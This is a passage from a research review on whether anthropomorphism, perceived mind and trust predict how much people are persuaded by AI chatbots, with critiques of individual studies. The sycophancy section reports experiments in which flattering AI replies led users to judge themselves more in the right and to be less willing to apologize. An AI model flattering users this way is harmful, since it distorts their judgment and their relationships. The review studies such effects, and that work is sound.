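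Swoopes and colleagues did not break down their results by IDAQ score, so this result does not count against the IDAQ. With only 19 participants, a correlation would have needed to be about 0.46 to reach significance. Most participants were studying computer science, and their scores were low on average. That fits Epley and colleagues' idea that people who know how a machine works anthropomorphize less, and it left few high scorers to compare with the rest.

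### Wanting a robot as a pet

The IDAQ did predict how receptive people were to robot pets in one survey. Macdonald, Fiani and colleagues (2026), in *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, showed 163 people one-minute videos of five robots: two modeled on animals, one that looked like a small person, one that looked like a machine with a personality, and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. After each video, people rated how receptive they were to having that robot as a household pet. Their ratings correlated with their IDAQ scores at 0.21, so the trait explained about 4% of the variation.

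The correlation is less certain than it looks, because the 815 ratings came from only 163 people. If each person had rated all five robots alike, the survey would be only as informative as one with 163 ratings, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.35. Even in that worst case, the correlation is probably above zero.

Anthropomorphism probably matters more here than in a quiz about a video, because a pet is meant to be company and somebody who thinks a robot can't feel anything has less reason to want one. Macdonald and colleagues found that 46% of respondents objected to robot pets on principle because they are artificial. Nobody in the survey met a robot or heard one make an argument, so the results don't show whether people would believe what a robot told them. They do suggest that the IDAQ can predict how people respond to machines when the response depends on whether the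 machine seems to have an inner life.

### Trust in language models

The strongest claim for a rival trait comes from Talk2AI, an Italian project. For *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk with an AI once a week for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek or a small Mistral model. Each person discussed the same topic every week, either climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety. Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their views, then exchanged ten messages with the AI.

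Before each conversation, participants filled in questionnaires on trust in language models (the TILLMI), need for cognition and personality. Afterwards they rated how convinced they still were of their first arguments, how much the conversation had altered their views, and how human it had felt. They also said how they would split an imaginary 100 euros between themselves and a charity.

The researchers then tried to predict these answers from an initial set of 58 features, including age, education, personality and the emotional tone of the messages. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It explained 34% of the variation in self-reported opinion change, and trust in language models was the most important predictor. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also reported more change.

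Carrillo and colleagues did not measure trait anthropomorphism, so their results can't show whether trust predicts influence better than the IDAQ does. It is also unclear how much their opinion-change rating measures influence. Participants who say that a conversation changed their views may mean that they now hold a different opinion, or only that the AI made some good points. Those who already trust chatbots may be readier to report a change, and agreeable people may report one to be nice. People who started out highly convinced of their arguments rarely became much less so. Carrillo and colleagues say that the rating is better read as a feeling of having been influenced than as a measure of lasting belief change.

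Every participant talked with an AI, so the study has no untreated group to show how people would have answered after four weeks of chatting about something else. The title's claim that AI can persuade *only* susceptible people requires that comparison. Some participants reported more change than others, but this would happen even if the AI had moved everyone's beliefs by the same amount.

The timing of the trust questionnaire is another problem. Participants answered it before every session, so by the second week their trust could already reflect how the first conversation had gone. Someone who found the AI convincing in week one might both trust it more and report more change in week two. Using only the trust scores from before the first conversation would avoid this.

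The 34% figure may also be too high. Carrillo and colleagues tested the forest with five-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on four-fifths of the data and tests it on the remaining fifth. But each person contributed four sessions, and the researchers don't say whether they kept a person's sessions together. If they split the sessions at random, about 99% of those in each test set would come from someone who also had a session in the training data. The forest could then learn that a 43-year-old with a certain household size, education and personality tends to answer 70, and predict a similar answer for the same person in the test set. This would make it seem better at predicting who is susceptible than it is.

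Their other analysis, a linear mixed model that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, gives some idea of how much this could matter. All the measured features together explained 17% of the variation in reported opinion change. Letting each participant have their own average raised this to 55%. So there are large, stable differences between people that the questionnaires don't capture, and a forest that recognizes people could pick up some of them. The comparison isn't exact, because a forest can also detect curves and interactions that the linear model misses. Even so, trust accounts for only part of the 17% explained by the measured features.

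Selection could have affected the results too. The researchers invited 2,545 people, and 814 completed all four conversations. Those who dislike or distrust AI may have been more likely to drop out, in which case the study would provide little evidence about them.

### Checking answers and knowing about AI

A trait could also affect an AI's influence after a conversation, by changing whether people check what it told them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The researchers had a chatbot display correct answers to three questions and wrong answers to the other three. Participants could consult other sources, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

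Some people checked every answer, while others never checked. Their existing attitudes toward chatbots, including trust, explained the decision to check better than any feature of the answers did. A warm conversational style made people agree more with the chatbot when it was wrong.

Most persuasion experiments would miss differences in whether people later check a claim, because participants rate their beliefs immediately, before they have had any reason to look something up. Two people might shift by the same ten points in a laboratory, but one of them might check the claim that evening and drop it. Yazan and colleagues found that consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but ordinary web search was not. They also found that people who knew more about chatbots answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong.

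But knowing about AI does not always make people harder to persuade. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek. They measured attitudes before and after the conversation, which is clearly better than asking people whether they changed their minds. For three groups, the chatbot received information about participants' demographics, their views of the risks, or both. The fourth group got generic replies. Attitudes became more favorable in all four groups.

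Among people who saw the food as risky, those with more experience of AI or more trust in science were less affected by personalized messages, while those with more knowledge of AI gained more from them. Xi and colleagues had expected both AI literacy and trust in science to increase the response. Experience and knowledge are both parts of AI literacy, so a researcher who combined them into one score might have concluded that AI literacy has no effect.

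All four groups heard arguments for the food, so the experiment can compare personalized with generic persuasion but can't show how attitudes would have changed without any persuasion. The participants were also unusual, since 94% had some college education and 87% lived in cities.

Need for cognition and AI knowledge could confound any future test of anthropomorphism as a moderator, because people high in either should anthropomorphize less. If those people also change their beliefs more, people who score low on the IDAQ will look easier to persuade for reasons unrelated to anthropomorphism. Suppose each standard deviation of need for cognition raises the AI's effect by 0.20 standard deviations, and the trait correlates at −0.25 with anthropomorphism. The estimated moderation by anthropomorphism would then be 0.05 too low, enough to hide a real effect of that size.

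### Absence or low power

The table lists the findings on stable traits.

| Study | Trait | Outcome | N | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basoah and colleagues, African American English speakers | IDAQ | Choosing the AI's answer | 399 | r = 0.01 |
| Basoah and colleagues, queer slang speakers | IDAQ | Choosing the AI's answer | 406 | r = −0.02 |
| Basoah and colleagues, both groups | IDAQ | Rated trust in the AI | 399 and 406 | r = 0.03 to 0.15 |
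| Swoopes and colleagues | IDAQ | Rated trust and humanlikeness | 19 | No analysis by IDAQ score |
| Macdonald and colleagues | IDAQ | Receptivity to a robot pet | 163 people, 815 ratings | r = 0.21 |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Trust in language models | Self-reported opinion change | 770 | Leading predictor; all features together explain 17% in the mixed model |
| Yazan and colleagues, *The Decision to Verify* | Prior trust in chatbots | Checking the chatbot's answers | 199 | One of the main drivers |
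| Xi and colleagues | AI experience, trust in science, AI knowledge | Change in attitude to genetically modified food | 813 | Smaller with experience and trust in science, larger with knowledge, among people who saw the food as risky |

Only the two reliance results from Basoah and colleagues are real nulls for the IDAQ, and low power is not a good explanation for them. The two groups together include 805 people, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. The combined correlation is about −0.01, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.06.

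Measurement error also can't explain why the trait predicted reliance so poorly. Hortensius and colleagues found an IDAQ reliability of 0.80, and correcting for it raises the top of the interval only from 0.06 to 0.07. The reliance score must have contained some noise too, but not enough to hide every correlation, since it correlated at 0.26 to 0.39 with people's stated trust in the AI. However, people gave those trust ratings after the task.

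A correlation of 0.06, the top of the interval, would also make little practical difference. Individual reliance scores had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so someone one standard deviation above average on the IDAQ would accept the AI's answer about 2 percentage points more often. For quick factual questions, the trait's overall relationship with reliance is either absent or too small to matter. A correlation of 0.03 could still exist, but detecting it would require about 8,700 people.

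However, if the five technology questions in the IDAQ predict reliance and the questions about fish and mountains don't, the total score will dilute the relationship. Basoah and colleagues report correlations only for the overall score, but anyone with their data could easily check the technology questions separately.

The null result is much weaker evidence about belief change. A person who argues with a chatbot about vaccines has an opinion to defend, a reason to wonder whether the chatbot understands them, and time to decide what sort of mind it has. A person answering a question about the color of a watch has none of these. Everybody in the dialect study also received AI suggestions, so the researchers could not separate a difference in response to the AI from a general preference for working things out alone.

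Researchers could settle the question by adding the IDAQ to a large persuasion study like that of Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), which had 76,977 participants. A study of that size, with half its participants in a control group, could detect a moderation as small as 0.02 standard deviations.

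## Perceived mind as a predictor of who is moved

Perceived mind is a more direct measure than a general anthropomorphism questionnaire, because it concerns the AI giving the advice rather than fish, mountains and cars. In the most detailed study so far, people who thought ChatGPT was intelligent took more of its advice, and people who thought it could feel took less. In other studies, making an AI seem more human usually changed how people described it but had much less effect on how far they trusted it.

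### A quiz about country populations

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 US adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could switch to it. This advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as participants' own first answers.

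The advice contradicted people's first answers on 39% of questions, or about 15 per person, and people switched in 58% of these disagreements. This advice-taking rate had a standard deviation across people of about 37 percentage points in each half of the quiz, whereas chance alone would have produced about 18 if everyone had been equally willing to switch. So some people deferred to the advice much more than others, and perceived mind might help explain why.

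Participants also rated the extent to which ChatGPT has conscious experiences, on a scale from 1 to 100, and how capable it is of 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence and ten to experience. Ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. On the consciousness question, 43% of participants gave the lowest possible rating.

Consciousness ratings correlated at −0.10 with advice-taking, but this is weak evidence for a negative relationship, since a Bayesian analysis slightly favored no correlation. The evidence against a positive relationship is much stronger, because the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if people who saw the AI as more conscious took more advice.

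The two dimensions of perceived mind were better predictors. Advice-taking rose with attributed intelligence and fell with attributed experience, holding the other dimension constant. The published coefficients appear to apply to someone who scores zero on the other dimension, so the estimates here are adjusted to describe an average participant. People who attributed one standard deviation more intelligence took the advice about 11 percentage points more often. Those who attributed one standard deviation more experience took it about 9 points less often, though because the published figures are rounded, the exact estimate could be anywhere from 3 to 14.

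*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* suggests that the signs differ because people expect machines to compute and plan but treat feeling as a defining feature of being human. Attributing intelligence to an AI therefore rarely conflicts with thinking of it as a machine. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts.

The study had no control group that answered a second time without advice, so some people may have switched only because they doubted their first answer. The result for perceived experience also depends on relatively few people, since most participants thought ChatGPT felt little or nothing.

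The intelligence result may tell us little about anthropomorphism. Two of the ten intelligence ratings asked about "knowing" and "memory", and somebody who thinks ChatGPT knows a lot has an obvious reason to accept its answer about Colombia. The result is therefore close to finding that people take advice from sources they consider well informed. It is still useful for predicting who will be influenced, but it could occur without any tendency to treat machines as people.

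Taking the quiz could also have changed people's view of ChatGPT, so the researchers randomized the order of the tasks. People who took the quiz first gave ChatGPT an average rating of 60 for intelligence and 14 for experience, compared with 58 and 11 among those who rated it first. Neither difference was significant, so the quiz itself is unlikely to have produced the pattern, but participants may have formed their opinions in earlier conversations with ChatGPT.

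Use of other AI products is a possible confounder. People who more often used social AI, such as the companion app Replika, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, while frequent users of voice assistants such as Siri took more of its advice. People who talk to a companion app may come to see AI as good for company but poor for information. If so, the kind of AI they have used could explain both how conscious they think ChatGPT is and how much of its advice they take.

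### How one score can hide two relationships

Suppose each standard deviation of attributed intelligence raises the advice-taking rate by 10 percentage points, and each standard deviation of attributed experience lowers it by 10. Here are four invented users, with their ratings in standard deviations from the average:

| | Intelligence | Experience | Single score (average of the two) | Advice-taking rate |
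|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | +1 | −1 | 0 | 78% |
| Luis | +1 | +1 | +1 | 58% |
| Dana | −1 | −1 | −1 | 58% |
| Mark | −1 | +1 | 0 | 38% |

Luis has the highest single score and Dana the lowest, but they take the same amount of advice. Priya and Mark have identical single scores, but she takes about twice as much advice as he does. A researcher who looked only at the single score would conclude that perceived mind is unrelated to influence.

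The cancellation does not depend on how closely the two dimensions are related. If I and E are the standardized ratings, ρ is their correlation, and advice-taking is c + bI − bE plus noise, then

covariance of advice-taking with (I + E) = b(1 + ρ) − b(1 + ρ) = 0

Measuring only one dimension understates its effect, because people who see more feeling in an AI also tend to see more intelligence in it. The slope for experience alone is −b(1 − ρ), so if the two ratings correlate at ρ = 0.4, the 10-point drop shrinks to 6.

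The consciousness question works like a single score that combines both dimensions of perceived mind, with more weight on experience. In Gray and colleagues' study of 13 characters, consciousness was about equally related to both dimensions. Colombatto and colleagues found that, for ChatGPT, it was related to both but more strongly to experience. The stronger link to experience would explain why the correlation between perceived consciousness and advice-taking was slightly negative rather than zero.

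The IDAQ total also combines the two dimensions, so its near-zero correlation with accepting an AI's answers could partly reflect two opposite relationships that offset each other. It could equally mean that the trait has little effect on either dimension.

### Stated trust and actual behavior

At the end of the experiment, participants said how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice, both on the quiz and in general. Their ratings of how conscious ChatGPT is had a correlation of 0.25 with general trust and 0.11 with trust on the quiz. But people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice.

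Stated trust did predict advice-taking, with a correlation of 0.41 for general trust and 0.58 for trust on the quiz. If consciousness ratings were related to advice-taking only through general trust, we would expect a correlation of about 0.25 × 0.41, or 0.10. The observed correlation was about −0.10. So although people who see more consciousness in ChatGPT report more trust in it, something else about them or their view of it works against taking its advice.

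One possibility is that "trust in general" includes things other than accuracy. A person might trust ChatGPT to be kind, or to keep them company, without trusting its answer about the population of Germany. Another is that some people give high ratings to everything. Colombatto and colleagues note that Kulms and Kopp found a similar gap in an earlier experiment, where making an agent more humanlike affected reported trust more than trusting behavior.

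*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found a similar gap in a study of donations. It gave chatbots different personalities and measured how much participants donated. Participants trusted a pessimistic chatbot 0.22 points less than an optimistic one and thought it less competent. None of the three aspects of personality had an effect on donations that was significant at the 5% level.

Users who thought ChatGPT was conscious were not the most likely to follow it on the population quiz, although a survey of trust would suggest that they would be. A safety team that relied on such a survey could therefore worry about the wrong people.

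### Beyond factual questions

A population quiz is a good way to study advice, because the answers are objective and most people would find ChatGPT helpful. But participants had no opinion to defend, as in the video quiz that Basoah and colleagues used. The advice was no more accurate than the participants were, so switching answers didn't help or harm them on average. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 62.7% before the advice.

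Colombatto and colleagues say that the capacity for emotion might matter more than intelligence when people ask about relationships or mental health. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner may want an adviser that understands what it is like to be hurt, so people who attribute more feeling to an AI could be more likely to take its advice. On a moral question, people might doubt that a machine without feelings can judge cruelty. On a political question, an AI that seems to have intentions might also seem to have an agenda. We can't tell from the quiz results whether any of these effects occur.

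Kadambi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either a factual topic (biology or US history) or a personal one (a healthy lifestyle or relationships) with a chatbot. In one half of the experiment, participants rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4.1 out of 7 on personal topics and 3.3 on factual ones. Those who discussed personal topics also felt closer to the chatbot, but they did not trust it more. This shows that personal topics make an AI seem more human. It doesn't show whether people who see more feeling in the AI during a conversation about relationships are more or less willing to do what it suggests.

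The relationship can also depend on how much a person knows about the topic. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use a financial adviser with different humanlike designs. Among people who knew little about finance, those who found the adviser more humanlike trusted its competence more, and through that trust saw less risk in following it. Among people who knew a lot, those who found it more humanlike saw more risk. A study that averaged the two groups could easily have missed both patterns. The study measured ratings of trust and risk, and it did not randomly assign how humanlike the adviser seemed to each person.

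### Experiments that make an AI seem more human

Randomly assigning humanlike cues avoids confounding by people's other characteristics, but a cue can change more than one perception at once. Researchers should therefore check which kind of mind a cue made people see.

Kadambi and colleagues varied the chatbot's character directly. Each of their 115 participants, mostly students, had 18 short exchanges with a version of Google's Gemini. For about half the participants, the researchers instructed the model to show low, medium or high warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy and affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings).

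Going from low to high warmth raised the chatbot's perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points on a 7-point scale, while competence had no detectable effect on it. High competence raised trust by 2.3 points, and high warmth raised it by only 0.6. Cognitive empathy raised trust by 0.5 points. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust. Most of the gains came between the low and medium levels, so a chatbot that is already fairly warm may gain little from being warmer.

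All of these outcomes were ratings of trust, closeness and usefulness, and participants did not have to act on the chatbot's advice or report a change of belief. But the pattern fits the population quiz. Apparent competence mattered most for trust, and appearing to share the user's feelings made the chatbot seem human but not more reliable.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that included a measure of behavior. In it, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the US chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The experiment varied two sets of cues, one for presentation (including a name, a human emoji, informal language and humanlike delays before replying) and one for sociability (including warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions).

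With both sets turned up, people rated the chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike on a 5-point scale and wrote more messages, but they did not rate it as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. They then played a trust game, in which a player gives points to a partner in the hope that the partner will return some. The number of points people entrusted to the most and least humanlike versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and the researchers could rule out an effect as large as 0.20.

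Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because people's view of the AI's competence stayed the same. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it did not vary competence. Handing over points also differs from believing a claim. Someone can trust a partner to play fair without accepting its view of immigration, and the conversations deliberately avoided such sensitive subjects.

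The average may not show differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design increased stated trust, engagement and the sense that the AI was a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but low sociability reduced stated trust and made people less inclined to use the AI again. Such differences would matter for safeguards, since a warning based on the average would suit neither country.

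But it is too early to rely on this finding. Each version had only about 100 people per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. The researchers also compared three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would be significant by chance alone. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory and do not draw firm conclusions about particular countries.

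Adding a voice had a clearer effect on whether people believed what the AI told them. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 Americans asked a simulated language model 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, but half also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud. Separately, the answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

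The voice made the system seem slightly more human, by about 0.7 points on a scale that runs to 25. People who heard it also rated the answers as more accurate. Accuracy ratings are closer to a measure of belief than general trust ratings are, because they concern particular claims, but the researchers did not ask what participants believed beforehand. The voice had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall or, generally, on whether they said they would check an answer elsewhere.

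The word "I" had a much smaller effect. It did not make the system seem more human, and it raised accuracy ratings for medication but lowered them for careers. Cohn and colleagues suspect people may have skipped the opening phrase after seeing it 20 times.

They also found that people who thought the system was more humanlike rated it as much more trustworthy. But one of the five items in their human-likeness score was a rating of the system's competence, so perceived competence may explain part of that relationship. If human-likeness itself caused the trust, the voice, which raised that score by 0.7 points, should also have raised the odds of a higher trust rating by about 20%. They found no significant effect on trust, but they could have missed one that small.

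*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed data from 1,485 of the same participants, so it is not independent evidence. Generation Z, then aged 18 to 26, rated the system as less humanlike and less trustworthy than any other generation did. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, gave it above-average ratings for human-likeness but below-average ratings for accuracy, so a group can see a system as relatively humanlike and still be relatively skeptical of its answers.

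The voice raised ratings of human-likeness and accuracy by similar amounts in every generation. Age was therefore related to how people saw the system, but it didn't detectably change their response to the voice. All the answers were accurate as far as the researchers knew, so the skepticism of the youngest and oldest groups wasn't protecting them from errors. The study can't show whether either group would be better at spotting a wrong answer.

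### Studies that measured beliefs

Ratings of an AI can also fail to reveal its influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants' moral judgments shifted after they talked with a chatbot that argued for a different view, but they did not rate it as significantly more likable or convincing than the control chatbot. With only 53 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings, but a researcher relying on those ratings would have had little reason to suspect that anyone's views had changed.

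Flattery is a useful test case because a flattering AI can seem warm and understanding. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on conflicts between people. In the first, 804 participants read about a conflict in which most people had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. The AI's reply either took that person's side or did not, and its style was either humanlike or machinelike. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of chat.

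Participants who got the flattering reply judged the person, or themselves, to be more in the right, by 2.0 points on a 7-point scale in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, and they trusted the AI more. The effect on judgment held whether the AI's style was humanlike or machinelike.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, because the effect of flattery barely changed when they adjusted for personality, attitudes to AI and other traits. That doesn't follow, because random assignment keeps the average effect stable under this adjustment whether or not people differ in susceptibility. Only the size of each trait's interaction with flattery could show who is susceptible.

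Flattery may have a different effect on choices. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that conversations with a chatbot made people's choices across 30 tasks less polarized. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices more polarized. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because feeling more justified in a quarrel and making a more extreme choice are different outcomes. But it would be unwise to assume that a flattering AI pushes everyone further in the direction they already lean.

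Ballot and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between perceived mind and belief change in their COVID-19 debates. This is still the closest thing to a direct test of whether the two are related. The estimate comes from about 185 people who knew they were talking to an AI, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.16, so a weak relationship in either direction remains possible.

Among the same people, belief in the favorable stereotype of machines correlated with belief change at 0.33. As in the population quiz, a favorable view of the AI as a source predicted influence, but a view of it as a being with its own will did not. However, Ballot and colleagues measured both views after the debate, so the debate could have shaped them. They also didn't ask separately about intelligence and feelings. A stronger test would collect the 20 capacity ratings before the debate and compare the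 results with those of a control group.

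## How perceived mind changes with use

Perceived mind could be a cause of an AI's influence, a result of it, or both. Experiments show that a few sample replies, a short video or a month of friendly conversation can change how much mind people see in an AI. There is much less evidence on whether a change of belief can also change it.

### A first look at a chatbot

In *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) tested the effect of brief exposure to models such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude in four experiments. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's replies, others talked to one, and both groups rated its intelligence and experience. Exposure increased perceived intelligence and, in some cases, perceived experience, according to a column by one of the researchers, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026).

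Reading examples sometimes had a larger effect than a live conversation. The researcher attributes this to many participants using the live chatbot like a search engine, whereas the examples also showed humor and creativity. This may also explain why Colombatto and colleagues found no significant rise in ratings of ChatGPT after 40 pieces of bare quiz advice.

People with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphize saw more mind in the chatbots, as did people who had used chatbots more. The first finding supports the link between trait and perceived mind, which is the first step in the chain from trait to perceived mind to belief shift. Some of the earlier evidence for that link came from people's responses to a cartoon. Neither finding shows that these people believed more of what the chatbots told them.

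*Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, states in its full title that individual differences moderate the effect of exposure. This is a stronger claim than that of the 2026 column, which describes only the overall difference between high and low scorers. If it is correct, exposure would change the gap between the two groups instead of raising everyone's ratings by the same amount.

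*Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis by Jacobs, found that lonelier people attributed more experience to language models but not more intelligence, and that this link depended on how much they had used such models before. A study that combined experience and intelligence into one score could easily miss the link. The result gives no reason to expect lonely people to defer to an AI on factual questions, since people who attributed more experience to ChatGPT took less of its quiz advice.

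### What people hear about AI

People can also change their view of an AI without using it. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos each lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

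The companion video led people to attribute more mind to language models than the other videos or no video did, and a follow-up with 604 people nine months later replicated this. The machine and tool videos changed people's feelings about language models and trust in them, but not how much mind they attributed to them. In the follow-up, the machine video also made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. So a message can make people more careful with an AI's answers without changing how much mind they see in it.

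The companion video described language models as having intentions, and participants rated the models' intentions shortly afterwards. Some participants may have repeated what they had just heard. The experiment also doesn't show how long the change lasted.

Subtler wording seems to have much less effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), people read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The study collected 815 responses, including those from a separate group that read about the dangers of AI. The anthropomorphic wording had little or no effect on opinions about five topics, including who is responsible when AI causes harm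 and whether humans might lose control of it. The text about dangers did change opinions, so the method could detect an effect of reading.

Hou and colleagues measured opinions about AI, not perceived mind, so their result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues'. Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025) is a closer comparison. Stone gave 529 people news stories with either anthropomorphic or computational metaphors and found no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to language models. The results probably differ because the companion video argued openly for a view of AI, while the news stories only implied one. Readers have also often seen phrases like "the AI thinks", so one more article may have little effect.

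### One cue, opposite reactions

A cue that makes an AI seem conscious to one person can make it seem less conscious to another. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 South Korean adults to rate how conscious an AI seemed in each of 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus. Three researchers had scored every passage on eight features, such as knowledge, empathy and fluency. Kang and colleagues then fitted a separate statistical model for each participant:

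rating = c₀ + c₁ × fluency + c₂ × knowledge + … + error

If c₁ is positive, that person sees more consciousness in fluent passages, and if it is negative, they see less.

The features predicted the ratings of 82 participants. Passages in which the AI reflected on itself or expressed emotions tended to get higher ratings, and passages in which it displayed knowledge tended to get lower ones. Kang and colleagues sorted the participants by their rating patterns and found seven groups. Fluency, which included metaphors, humor and casual speech, lowered ratings in one group and raised them in another. Perhaps some people take a good joke as a sign of a person and others take it as a sign of a polished product, but the researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons.

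Making a chatbot plainer could therefore reduce perceived mind in some users and increase it in others. The average effect might be close to zero, and a single trait score might not predict how a given user will react.

The seven groups are less certain, because they average only about 12 people each and this kind of analysis always produces groups. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, left out one person at a time and recovered the original group for 79 of the 82 people. The sorting is therefore consistent within the sample, but a new sample could produce different groups.

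After rating the passages, participants judged how likely it was that the AI had subjective consciousness. These judgments correlated at 0.31 with how often they used chatbots and at 0.34 with how much they knew about language models. The correlation with knowledge goes against Epley and colleagues' prediction that people who know how a technology works will anthropomorphize it less. For the correlation with use, causation could run in either direction, since people who see a mind in a chatbot may enjoy talking to it more.

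### Three weeks with a companion

Studies that follow people for weeks can show more about the direction of influence, if they measure things in the right order. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Of these, 155 finished, including 78 in the chatbot group. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated how much experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness Replika or the games had.

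The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or participants' reports of how the daily activity had affected their relationships. The *desire to connect*, which meant wanting company, support or someone to talk to right now, predicted how much people later anthropomorphized Replika (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness on day 1 didn't (0.03). So wanting company may matter more for anthropomorphism than being lonely does.

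People who anthropomorphized Replika more also reported that it had a larger impact on their relationships (r = 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano conclude that anthropomorphism mediates the link between the desire to connect and this impact. In their model, each extra point of desire to connect went with 0.54 points more anthropomorphism, and each extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 points more impact. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.16 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.33).

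Participants rated their desire to connect before they first used Replika, so that measure clearly came before anthropomorphism. But they rated anthropomorphism and social impact in the same surveys, so the order of those two is unclear. For example, someone might decide that Replika has a mind because it seems to have helped them get on with their family.

People who saw more mind in the word games also reported more social impact from them, with a coefficient of 0.31, almost the same as for Replika. Presumably few people believe that a word game understands them, so part of this link may come from some people's habit of giving high ratings. The study also measured reported effects on relationships rather than changes in belief, so it doesn't show that anthropomorphism mediates persuasion.

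### Four weeks of warmer and colder AI

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

At average levels of use, people were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot when it used a voice than when it used text, the opposite of what we would expect if humanlike cues made people dependent. On a scale from 1 to 5, dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 lower with the engaging one, though these differences shrank with heavier use. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent at the end, but they chose how long to talk, so dependence could have caused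 the extra use. The study also had no group that went without AI, so it can't show whether chatting for a month changed anyone's loneliness.

Participants who thought the chatbot shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it, and those who trusted it more were more dependent. Participants who thought it showed concern for them socialized slightly more with other people. Fang and colleagues asked about these perceptions only at the end of the four weeks, so the results don't show whether the perceptions or the outcomes came first. They describe the results as sources of hypotheses.

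The strongest evidence that the AI's behavior changes perceived mind comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers directly changed the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional topics or UK policy.

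At the end of the study, people who had talked to the warmer versions rated AI assistants as seeming 11 points more conscious on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to the colder ones. Their belief that AI really is conscious and can feel was also 5 points stronger. Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the AI's manner caused these differences. But nobody answered these questions at the start, so part of each difference may come from the colder versions lowering the ratings rather than the warmer ones raising them.

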